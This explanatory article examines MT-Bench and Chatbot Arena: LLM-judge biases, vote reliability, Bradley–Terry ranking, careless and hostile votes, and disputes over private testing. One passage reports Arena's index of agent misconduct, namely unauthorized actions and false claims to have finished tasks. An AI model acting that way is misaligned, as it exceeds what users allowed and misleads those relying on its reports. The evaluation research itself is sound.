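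Scoring each rater against the others, as He and colleagues do, would leave no label for an MT-Bench comparison with one vote and only one person's label for a comparison with two. *BayesJudge* (2026), which combines human and LLM verdicts statistically, faced this limit. It used only the 303 comparisons with exactly two human votes and set aside a fifth of them for testing. Predicting one human vote from the other was right 65.6% of the time, close to the human–human rates from 2023. The new method reached 71.3% and the best alternative 67.2%, a difference of only a few votes in a test set of about 60 comparisons.

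### The second turn

In the second turn, each model continues from its own first answer, so the two models may face different tasks even though the user's words are the same. One question asks for five ideas for turning famous artworks into interactive experiences for children. The follow-up asks for a concrete plan, with a budget, for "your second example". One model's second example was Salvador Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory*, and the other's was the *Mona Lisa*. A rater has to compare plans for two different paintings and remember which model proposed which.

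GPT-4 at first failed at this because Zheng and colleagues had split the two turns into separate prompts, which made it hard for GPT-4 to find the earlier answers. In the artwork case, it took the second example from the wrong conversation. It then graded the answers as if the user had asked for a plan for the *Mona Lisa*, and marked down the model that had correctly written about the Dalí.

To solve this, they put both complete conversations into one prompt, first all of Assistant A's and then all of Assistant B's. They report that this greatly reduced such mix-ups, but they give no error rate for either design. They say they also asked the judge to focus on the second question. The published prompt for scoring a single conversation contains this request, but the one for comparing two conversations does not. GPT-4's second-turn verdicts may therefore partly reflect the first answers.

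Raters may be right to consider the first answer when they judge the second. If a model gave a poor list of artworks and then a good plan for one of them, a user might care about both. But an analyst who treats the two votes on a question as separate evidence will count a bad first answer twice, once when raters judge it directly and again when it spoils the follow-up. This could easily happen with the mathematics question about f(2).

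Although the task was more complicated on the second turn, GPT-4 agreed with people as often as on the first, and people agreed with each other slightly more often, possibly because the follow-ups separated the models better. Zheng and colleagues found that people favoured Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 more strongly on the second turn than on the first, and wider gaps make comparisons easier.

### The judge tests of 2023

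Zheng and colleagues also used MT-Bench material to look for faults in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 as judges. The error rates apply only to those models, but much of the later work followed the design of these tests.

The test for position bias used two GPT-3.5 answers to each first-turn question, and each LLM judge compared them in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. When the verdict changed, the judges nearly always favoured whichever answer came first. The test was deliberately hard, with answers so similar that people sometimes could not tell them apart either.

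Claude-v1 apparently favoured the first answer partly because of its label, "Assistant A", rather than its position. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the two assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 11.2% of cases, down from 75.0%, and its consistency rose to 56.2%.

They also compared answers from different models. GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the swap in 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, but in only 67.5% of those between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, which were much closer in quality. Its verdicts were also more consistent for mathematics and coding (86%) than for writing (42%) or the humanities (36%). Position bias was therefore worst on open-ended questions, where an LLM judge is most useful.

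Giving GPT-4 three worked examples of good judgments raised its consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same. The longer prompt also cost four times as much.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tests for verbosity bias, the tendency to favour longer answers, using 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 reworded each list, and the new items went before the originals, so a five-item list became a ten-item list with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two. GPT-3.5 praised one answer on molecular biology, which defined transcription and translation twice each, as more detailed. Because the test covers only repetition, it does not show whether GPT-4 also favoured longer answers whose extra material was new but unhelpful.

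The mathematics test used ten questions, with answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B shown in both orders, for 20 verdicts. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of them. GPT-4 could easily solve some of these problems itself. One asked for the total price of some books, which was $280, and GPT-4 got it right when asked directly. As a judge, it correctly worked out the amounts of $100, $90 and $90 but added them up to $295, the wrong total that one of the models had given.

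Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem before judging reduced the failures to six in 20, but it still sometimes copied a model's mistake into its own solution. Having GPT-4 first solve the problem without seeing the models' answers, then including its solution in the judging prompt, worked best and left three failures in 20.

The results on self-preference were less clear. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues said they could not tell whether this was real self-preference, because they had little data and no easy way to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

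Researchers are still working on the same faults. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a way to correct a judge's confidence after a verdict, and treats position, length and model family as the three documented biases of judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) replaces the early tests with 225 purpose-built pairs. A fair judge should call a tie in 200 of them, where, for example, the two answers are identical, one is about 2.8 times as long as the other, or only one has formatting. In the other 25, one answer is cut short and the complete one should win, which catches a judge that has simply learned to prefer shorter answers.

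### The labels in 2026

Researchers now use the MT-Bench votes mainly as a convenient test set for judges and ranking methods. *Judging the Judges* uses 400 of the 3,355 votes to measure how well a judge agrees with people when prompted in different ways, so each agreement rate has a margin of error of about five points. Frauen and colleagues use the votes as a small second example for a method that ranks models, alongside a much larger set from Chatbot Arena.

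Other papers borrow only the agreement rates. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional support, had three LLM judges compare responses. The judges agreed with one another on 66% to 76% of all verdicts and 82% to 91% of untied ones. The paper uses MT-Bench's rates of agreement between people, 63% and 81%, as reference points. But those rates come from different tasks and from six models of very unequal quality, so they cannot show how often people would agree about emotional support. Agreement between two LLM judges is also weak evidence that they agree with people. On MT-Bench's first turn, GPT-4 and Claude-v1 agreed with each other on 94% of untied comparisons, while each agreed with people on 85%.

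The larger problem is that the votes cover only six models, whose answers all date from the first half of 2023. No rater has compared a newer model's answers under the same conditions. The votes can test whether a judge recognises that GPT-4 wrote a better answer than LLaMA-13B, but they include few comparisons between two strong answers that differ in some detail, which matter more now. A current judge may also be marked wrong for noticing an error that a graduate student missed in a review of under two minutes. The questions and votes have been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them.

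Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, found that MT-Bench verdicts can often be predicted without reading the answers. They built a program to learn which model to use for which kind of request, and its predictions used only the question's category and which two models had answered. After training on 100 comparisons that it had selected for their usefulness, it predicted nearly 80% of the verdicts it had not been trained on. Those verdicts included GPT-4's as well as people's, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people. Still, a judge could apparently come close to 85% just by knowing which models tend to win.

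Roy and colleagues then tried the method on newer Chatbot Arena votes about five models, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. Even after 300 comparisons, it did little better than guessing. They suggest that strong models have become too similar for any one of them to dominate a whole category. Another possible reason is that the Arena questions had no category labels, so a program trained on MT-Bench's 80 questions had to predict them. In either case, much of a judge's high score on MT-Bench may come from differences between models that were obvious in 2023, and the judge would have to read the answers much more closely to do as well on newer models.

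## Chatbot Arena: users' own questions and votes

Chatbot Arena avoids MT-Bench's problem of ageing questions and answers because visitors bring new questions every day and the site keeps adding models. LMSYS opened it in April 2023 as a free public website, and it has since become a company called Arena. Relying on visitors for new material gives the organisers less control. They choose neither the questions nor the raters, and each comparison gets a single vote, from the person who asked the question.

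### One battle from start to finish

A "battle" begins when a visitor types a request. The site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side without the models' names. The visitor then votes for one of the models, "tie" or "both are bad". Chiang and colleagues give an example of a request that does not separate strong models from weaker ones. A visitor asked for a list of things to do with a girlfriend in Lille, France, and GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, wrote equally helpful lists.

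A visitor who can't decide may send another message to the same two models. Both receive the same text, so it has to make sense after two different answers. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, it then draws two new models, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. Votes count towards the ranking only if the visitor cast them before seeing the names. A reply can also reveal which model wrote it by mentioning the model's name or maker, so Chiang and colleagues removed conversations containing words such as "Claude" and "OpenAI".

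Voters get much looser instructions than MT-Bench's raters, who had a list of criteria and a warning about length. The 2024 site asked visitors to vote for the better model. Visitors needed no account and were not paid. In a 2025 introduction to the site, LMArena, as the company was then called, told them, "Everyone votes differently, and that's okay!"

Votes of "tie" and "both are bad" mean different things to users, but the ranking has not always distinguished them. In *Human level representation?*, a thread on the model- and data-sharing site Hugging Face, ehalit quoted early rating code that counted either vote as half a win for each model. Two excellent answers therefore had the same effect on the scores as two useless ones.

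### What people asked, and for how many turns

By January 2024 the site had collected 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users, covering 50 models and 149 languages. Users averaged fewer than three conversations each, too few to learn how most individual voters judge. About 77% of the conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese.

To see what people asked about, Chiang and colleagues had a program group similar prompts and GPT-4-Turbo name the groups. This produced 600 topics, the largest containing only 1% of the prompts. They then took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4-Turbo judge GPT-4's answers against Llama-2-70b-chat's. GPT-4 won 96.7% of comparisons on programming games in Python, 66.7% on writing poetry and 53.3% on film recommendations. These percentages are rough because each topic had only 30 prompts, and the judge was from the same model family as GPT-4. Still,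 the gap between coding and films is large enough to suggest that how easily a comparison produces a clear winner depends on the question as well as the models.

The conversations averaged 1.3 turns. Since each had at least one, at most about 30% can have had a second. If those that continued averaged three turns, only 15% would have continued. The Arena of 2024 was therefore mainly a single-turn benchmark, though it allowed multi-turn conversations. Because most of its votes came from short exchanges, a ranking built from all of them is weak evidence of how models handle long conversations.

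The longer conversations also probably include more pairs of similar answers, because the site invited people to keep chatting if they could not pick a winner. If an LLM judge agrees with voters less often on these conversations, the cause may be the similarity of the answers rather than the length of the conversation.

The mix has changed since then. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes an experiment, begun in March 2026, that turns 10% of direct chats, in which a user talks to a single chosen model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. Arena began counting these votes in May. These battles include the earlier conversation, and their prompts are longer, harder and more often about coding. The two models often have to continue a conversation that another model started, so the votes do not test whether a model can sustain a conversation of its own. Arena keeps only votes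 for one model or the other from these battles, so the share of ties in its data now depends partly on how many votes come from direct chats.

### How votes become scores

Early leaderboards used Elo, the chess rating system. Elo updates ratings after every game, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games. That makes sense for players who improve or decline, but less for a model that stays the same. Chiang and colleagues switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once.

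Chatbot Arena does not show every pair of models equally often, so it weights each vote in inverse proportion to the chance of showing that pair. If one pair appears four times as often as another, each of its votes gets a quarter of the weight. The weights matter because a language model may do better against one particular rival than its overall strength suggests. Without them, its score would depend on how often the site paired the two. If the Bradley–Terry model described voters perfectly, the weighting would make no difference on average.

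In the 2024 design, the chance of showing a pair depended on how much one more vote would narrow the uncertainty about its win rate. For a pair with n votes so far, that gain is proportional to

1/√n − 1/√(n + 1)

multiplied by a measure of how much the pair's results vary. If two pairs vary equally, one with 10 votes is about 30 times as likely to come up next as one with 100. In a simulation based on 213,576 real votes, random pairing needed 54% more votes than this method to estimate the win rates between pairs to a set precision. For the Bradley–Terry scores, which determine the ranking, it needed only 5% more. The method is thus much more useful for studying particular pairs than for ranking models.

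Arena has since adopted a simpler rule but kept the weighting. Under its policy document, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with extra battles for new and leading ones. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it.

Arena also adjusts for features of an answer that may win votes without making it better. LMSYS (2024) introduced "style control" for answer length and for the number of headings, bold passages and list items. The idea is to add a term to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length alone, a model with score x beats one with score y with probability

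1 / (1 + e^(y − x − bz))

where z is how much longer the first model's answer is and b is how strongly voters reward length. The program estimates b from the votes along with the scores. If long answers win more often whichever model writes them, b absorbs the advantage and the scores no longer include it. But useful detail also makes an answer longer, and the formula cannot tell detail from padding.

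Arena uses the same technique for two biases it found in battles that begin as direct chats. Voters favoured the model on the left, a position bias that automated judges also show. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns, perhaps because the style was more consistent.

### Finding careless voters

Some visitors vote without reading. Chiang and colleagues looked for them by comparing each vote with earlier votes on the same pair of models. If only 10% of earlier voters preferred a certain model, a vote for it gets a value of about 0.1, the probability that an ordinary voter would cast a vote that unusual. One such vote isn't suspicious, since people disagree, but ten in a row are. The test adds −2 × ln(0.1) to the voter's total for each of these votes, so the total is about 46 after ten. The threshold for ten votes is about 35 at the stricter of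 the two settings they tried, so the test would flag this voter. It runs at five random points in a voter's first 100 votes, which makes it harder to evade.

They tried this on 25 users whose inputs were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 normal users. At the stricter setting, the test flagged 13 of the 25 anomalous users and one normal user. The paper reports a true positive rate of 90%, but that is closer to the share of flagged users who were anomalous, 13 out of 14. The test missed nearly half of the anomalous users, many of whom behaved normally part of the time and so were harder to catch. Because the test looks for unusual choices between models, it would probably not catch someone who always votes for the more famous model's style if many other voters do too.

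Since September 2025, Arena has filtered out users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. It does not say in its changelog whether it uses the same test.

### Reading a current leaderboard

Arena multiplies the Bradley–Terry scores by a constant so that they look like chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On Arena (2026)'s text leaderboard of 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527 points and its sibling Gemini 4 Argon had 1,520. The seven-point lead implies that Carbon should beat Argon with probability

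1 / (1 + 10^(−7/400)) ≈ 0.51

Carbon would win about 51 of 100 battles between the two models, counting each tie as half a win. Few users would notice the difference. On software and IT prompts, Arena's top two models were only one point apart, which implies a win rate of 50.1% for the higher-rated model.

Even with larger gaps, the lower-rated model would still win fairly often. Carbon's 34-point lead over the fifteenth-place model implies a win rate of about 55%. Its 222-point lead over Granite 4.1 8B, a small and very cheap model from IBM, implies about 78%, so Granite would win more than a fifth of the time.

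Distinguishing a 51% win rate from 50% with the usual 95% confidence would take about 9,600 direct battles between two models. The leaderboard uses 9,241,799 votes, but its 427 models form 90,951 pairs, an average of only about 100 votes per pair. Many pairs have probably never been compared directly, since Arena retires old models. The Bradley–Terry model compensates with indirect evidence from battles against opponents that both models share.

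Each score therefore comes with a confidence interval, the range of scores reasonably consistent with the votes. Chiang and colleagues calculated these intervals with a formula that stays valid even when win rates do not follow the Bradley–Terry curve exactly. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from having a limited number of votes, so more votes would narrow them even if every voter shared the same bias.

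At first, a model's rank was one plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own, so several models could share first place. Since November 2025, Arena has given each model its own rank by score, along with a "rank spread" from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow. The best rank uses the old formula, and the worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of the model's own.

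The table applies this rule to the November scores. The intervals are invented, at five points either side for every model on the leaderboard.

| Model | Score | Invented interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | 1,522–1,532 | 1 to 2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | 1,515–1,525 | 1 to 4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 | 1,507–1,517 | 2 to 7 |

Carbon and Argon could be in either order. Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, even if their intervals don't. Carbon and Neon would count as tied because both spreads include second place, although Carbon's whole interval lies above Neon's. The intervals are therefore a better guide than the spreads for comparing two particular models.

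### Checking the votes against experts

Chiang and colleagues tested the quality of the votes by having two experts rejudge some of the battles. The researchers drew these at random from battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models, Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The published percentages suggest 160 battles for each pair. The experts were Berkeley graduate students who did not know which model had written which answer. They were told to check facts carefully with a search engine, and they spent three to five minutes on each battle, well over the time that MT-Bench's raters had. GPT-4 also judged the battles.

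| Agreement between | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Voter and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voter and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 and voter | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4 and expert 1 | 81.0% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4 and expert 2 | 78.5% | 79.3% |

The Chatbot Arena paper concludes that the votes were of decent quality, because voters agreed with experts on 72% to 83% of battles and the experts agreed with each other on 79% and 90%. It attributes most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no single right answer, and the somewhat lower agreement between voters and experts mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

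That explanation is plausible for people who vote quickly and for free, but the paper gives no count of such errors. The voters also knew better than the experts what they wanted, because they had written the prompts. An expert who prefers the more accurate answer may disagree with a voter who asked for something short. The gap between voters and experts appears mainly in the Llama battles. In the GPT-3.5 battles, voters agreed with the second expert more often than the first expert did, although with 160 battles each figure has a margin of error of about six points.

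A more serious problem is that GPT-4-Turbo won most of these battles. Against Llama-2-13B, it won 81.2% of battles according to the voters, and 89.4% and 86.9% according to the two experts. If those win rates contain no ties, a rater who always chose GPT-4-Turbo would have agreed with the experts 89% and 87% of the time, whereas the actual voters agreed with them 73% and 78% of the time. On the same assumption, kappa between voters and experts ranges from about −0.07 to 0.42 across the four comparisons, and kappa between the two experts is about 0.51 for the Llama battles and 0.16 for the GPT-3.5 battles. Chiang and colleagues do not say how they treated ties, which could change these values considerably. But the raw agreement percentages clearly depend heavily on the choice of such unequal models.

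The check gives more reason to trust the rankings. Voters, experts and GPT-4 all put GPT-4-Turbo far ahead of both rivals. The voters gave it a smaller lead than the experts did, as one would expect if some voted carelessly, since random votes pull a win rate towards 50%. Nobody repeated the test on models only a few points apart, where careless votes could matter more.

### How often GPT-4 agreed with voters in 2023

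Zheng and colleagues had already compared LLM judges with Arena voters in the paper that introduced MT-Bench. They randomly sampled about 3,000 votes on single-turn conversations from the first 30,000 votes. The sample came from 2,114 IP addresses and covered nine models, from GPT-4 down to weak early chatbots such as Dolly-12B.

| Judge | Agreement, all verdicts | Agreement, ties left out | Share of verdict pairs kept |
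|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, comparing answers | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-4, scoring answers separately | 60% | 85% | 59% |
| GPT-3.5, comparing answers | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude, comparing answers | 53% | 84% | 48% |

GPT-4's figures are very close to its 66% and 85% on MT-Bench's first turn, even though the Arena's voters were anonymous and wrote their own questions. As on MT-Bench, most disagreements were over whether there was a winner. The percentages imply that GPT-4 and the voter chose opposite winners in only about 8% of all comparisons, while in about 28% only one of them chose a winner.

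The similarity does not mean that the two benchmarks are equally hard. Both included several very weak models, which made many of the choices easy. Only one person voted on each Arena battle, so the Arena figures also can't be compared with how often humans agree with each other.

The difference between the 87% and the 75.6% from the expert check is also not evidence that GPT-4 became a worse judge. The models and questions were different, and if the 2024 figure includes ties, it should be compared with 64%.

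### The public votes

Most researchers who use the Arena to test judges work with the votes it has released. The 2023 release had about 30,000 conversations with votes. In July 2025, LMArena released a newer set of about 140,000 votes, which it used to demonstrate Arena-Rank, its public ranking code. Anyone can use the code and data to compute a leaderboard with confidence intervals, but they can't reproduce the official leaderboard because Arena publishes only a fraction of its votes. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from the same project, can't be used for this purpose because it contains no votes.

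The 2023 release includes the conversations. In its FAQ, Arena now describes its shared data as prompts, results and model pairings, and says it does not release full conversation logs, for reasons of privacy and method. These data would be enough to check a ranking, which requires only the names of the two models and the result of each comparison. They would not be enough to test an LLM judge, because the judge has to read the answers.

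The questions come from people who choose to use the site, whom Chiang and colleagues expected to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. In November 2026, software and IT prompts accounted for 3.1 million of the 9.2 million text votes. Arena publishes separate rankings for this and seven other occupational fields, and for "expert" prompts, the 5.5% that it considers hardest. Researchers can also split the public votes by topic before testing a judge, since programming questions may dominate an overall average.

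### Arena as a company

The Arena left LMSYS for its own website in September 2024 and became a company, LMArena, in 2025. In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026), and it was renamed Arena later that month. In a June 2026 post, *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported more than 10 million monthly visitors, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. The text leaderboard uses only a small part of these votes. The total presumably includes votes on images, video and code, and votes that do not count because the user could see the models' names.

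Arena's money comes from AI Evaluations, a service it launched in September 2025. Through it, Arena sells detailed reports on how models perform with its users. The customers are companies and model developers, including some whose models Arena ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported annualized revenue of $100 million, but noted that customers pay by usage, so the income may not recur.

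Developers can also test unreleased models on the site under code names. Once a model has enough votes, Arena privately gives the developer the results and conversation data. A developer may test several versions before choosing one to release, which critics say favours companies with the resources to do so. Arena marks scores based on pre-release votes as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes.

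Arena is also moving beyond pairwise votes. In its agent mode, models carry out tasks in several steps and can use tools such as a command line. By June 2026, users were taking more than five million turns a month in this mode. The agent leaderboard, which opened that month, relies heavily on users' behaviour, such as whether they download a file, express disapproval or ask the model to try again. In October, Arena added an index of misconduct by agents, including unauthorized actions and false claims to have finished a task. It also began using an LLM judge to decide whether a failed command was the agent's fault, because its earlier fixed rules had counted some correct tests as failures and missed some real errors.

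## How reliable Chatbot Arena votes and rankings are

A fault in Arena votes can distort tests of LLM judges but barely affect the ranking of models, or the reverse. If one voter in ten clicks left or right at random, a judge that matches every careful voter will still reach only 95% agreement, because half of the random clicks go against it. But with enough votes, the order of the models stays the same, because random clicks only pull every win rate towards 50%.

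### Voters became harder to please

Some models stay on the site unchanged for months, so visitors judge the same pairs at different dates. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used these votes to test whether voters' standards change. They took 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models with fixed versions, either dated releases such as gpt-4-0314 or models with published weights, and compared each pair only with itself over time. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

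Voters' choices between the two answers changed much less. From January to August 2024, when 92% of the votes were cast, the stronger model won about 66.5% of the votes that named a winner, with no trend. The margin of error allows for a change of about two points in either direction, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. Those extra votes replaced votes for a winner, and the share of ties stayed level. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes on a small set of models, and levelled off only in December.

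Chen and colleagues checked whether harder questions could explain the rise in rejections. They still found a rise of 1.63 points a month after adjusting for each prompt's language, whether it involved code or mathematics, and seven difficulty tags that a single LLM assigned by the same criteria throughout. On easy English prompts with a single message, the rise was 1.30 points a month. Their check for question difficulty is their weakest, because the vote log has no text and they could not compare votes on identical questions. Prompts that recurred very often showed a similar rise, but with so few votes that its margin of error included zero.

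A company could also give a fixed model new hidden instructions or a lower limit on answer length. Such changes would usually affect how much the model writes. Among pairs of models whose answers stayed about the same length, the rise was 1.16 points a month.

To check whether changes to the website explained the rise, Chen and colleagues searched its code history and found 56 changes to the voting page. When they compared only votes cast between consecutive changes, the rise was 1.03 points a month. The jumps at the eleven largest changes were no bigger, on average, than those at dates without a major change.

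The remaining explanation is that the voters changed. Individual voters seen over at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month, and those who judged the same pair more than a month apart became harsher by 2.30 points a month. Stricter voters replacing more lenient ones therefore doesn't fully explain the change, although newcomers were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived. Voters are identified by internet address, which several people may share, so the tracking of individuals is imperfect.

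Chen and colleagues' explanation is that people get used to better AI and judge old models by the new standard. An average model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers slightly more often at the end of the period (20.6%) than at the start (19.4%). The explanation is plausible, but the models improved so steadily that anything else that grew over the same months would fit the data equally well. It is also impossible to tell from the votes whether people raised their standards or read the answers more closely.

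"Both are bad" votes from 2023 and 2024 are not equivalent for testing a judge. A judge that rejects answers as often as voters did in early 2023 would look too lenient against votes from a year later. Votes for a winner are safer to combine across dates. Chen and colleagues also propose correcting for the drift by keeping some unchanged models on the site, measuring how much more often voters reject them each month, and subtracting that increase from other models' results. In their test on 18 models, this reduced the average drift from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

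The ranking is affected less, but the gaps between models can shrink if "both are bad" counts as half a win for each side. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of the votes that name a winner. If those votes fall from 70% to 56% of the total, about the drop seen in 2024, the stronger model's average score falls from 0.617 to 0.593. Its lead on the Arena's scale shrinks from 83 points to 66, even though it still wins two-thirds of the votes that name a winner.

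### Bad votes and close rankings

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how much careless voting could matter. They took about 55,000 public Arena votes on 64 models, replaced a share of them with random votes, and ranked the models again. Their headline result is that 10% of poor votes can move a model by up to five places. With random votes, this happened to two of the three models they checked:

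| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places with 5% random votes but rose five with 10%. A steady bias would have moved it in one direction, so the models in that part of the ranking probably had such close scores that a small disturbance could reorder them. The three models together also appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons. The test therefore shows that ranks in the crowded middle of a leaderboard change easily, but not that careless voters would move a clear leader by five places. Zhao and colleagues add that the share of careless Arena votes is unknown.

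Hostile votes do more damage because they all push in the same direction. When 10% of votes favoured a chosen model regardless of its answers, each of the three models rose by at least four places, and some rose by more than five. Far fewer hostile votes may be enough near the top of the rankings. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the leading ranks.

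Bad votes are hard to filter out because careful people disagree too. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students unlimited time to rate answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students rated five qualities separately, including reasoning and writing style. Chance-corrected agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, so disagreement on one answer is little evidence that a voter was careless. Zhao and colleagues think comparing how each user ranks the models overall may work better. The problem remains for judge tests, since a careless vote on a single comparison looks like any other label.

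Arena rankings can also depend on very few votes, even when nobody votes in bad faith. Huang and colleagues looked for the fewest votes they could remove to change the model in first place. In a public sample of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview, a slightly later version of the same model. Removing three changed which models made the top five.

In both deciding votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets affect Bradley–Terry scores more than expected results do, because each vote pulls on a score in proportion to how surprising it is. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a win pulls its score up by 0.05 units and a loss pulls it down by 0.95. Huang and colleagues used a fast approximation to find the most influential votes, then removed them and recalculated the ranking exactly.

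| Data | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is steadier because experts labelled carefully written questions. A simpler explanation is that it compares only six models, which differ widely in quality. Huang and colleagues found that a ranking's sensitivity depends on the gaps between scores. The basketball result also shows that a ranking can depend on a few outcomes even without careless voters.

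Two votes is a worst case, because Huang and colleagues chose the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. Losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader, and the official leaderboard used far more votes than this sample. The result does show that the two GPT-4 versions were practically tied, so their order meant very little. Confidence intervals help identify such unreliable rankings, but they are not always enough. In some of the datasets, one model was the sole leader even when ranked by confidence interval, but lost that status after Huang and colleagues removed a small share of the votes. These results don't make the individual labels less accurate.

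### Private testing and unequal access

The most public dispute about the Arena concerns what developers can do before a model appears on the leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes data on two million battles and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the Arena, and the team began the project after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its competitors.

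*The Leaderboard Illusion* counts private models on Chatbot Arena using battles collected from January to March 2025, in which the anonymous models were asked who had made them. It reports 10 from Google, none from academic labs, and 27 from Meta, all shortly before Meta released Llama 4. These counts are estimates because models do not always identify themselves correctly.

A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best score gains from luck even if the versions are identical. Suppose it enters 50 copies of one model, and each gets 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents. If 36% of the votes are ties or "both are bad", as in the 2023–24 vote log, each copy's score has a typical random error of about 5 points. On average, the highest of the 50 scores will be about 11 points above the model's true score.

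Singh and colleagues estimated a much larger gain by simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the result depended on how much the simulated versions differed in quality, and that Singh and colleagues had chosen that amount of difference arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. Luck alone would produce the same result in the example above, so this estimate apparently leaves out any gain from finding a version that voters really prefer.

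Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the live site, entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. The reply does not answer the objection, because a developer that can hide the lower score benefits from that noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between, though part of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions.

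LMArena said that any developer could test as many models as its capacity allowed, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It regards finding the version that people like best as a useful service. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. New votes correct a score that was high by chance, but a version that suits the Arena's voters will keep its advantage however many votes it gets. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought that LMArena's first replies missed the main point, which was that developers could choose the best of dozens of results and leave the others unpublished.

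In April 2025, the Arena's organisers said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025). They then added the version that Meta had released for download. The votes for the customised model may have been honest, but readers of the leaderboard could easily have mistaken its score for that of the released version.

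Singh and colleagues also complained that data from the Arena was shared unevenly. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all battles, while no model from Reka, a small startup, ever exceeded 3.3%. They estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%. LMArena answered that it showed the best models more often, whoever had made them, to give users a better experience. It also objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. This disagreement is mostly about definitions, since Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for those with published weights, which together come close to LMArena's figure.

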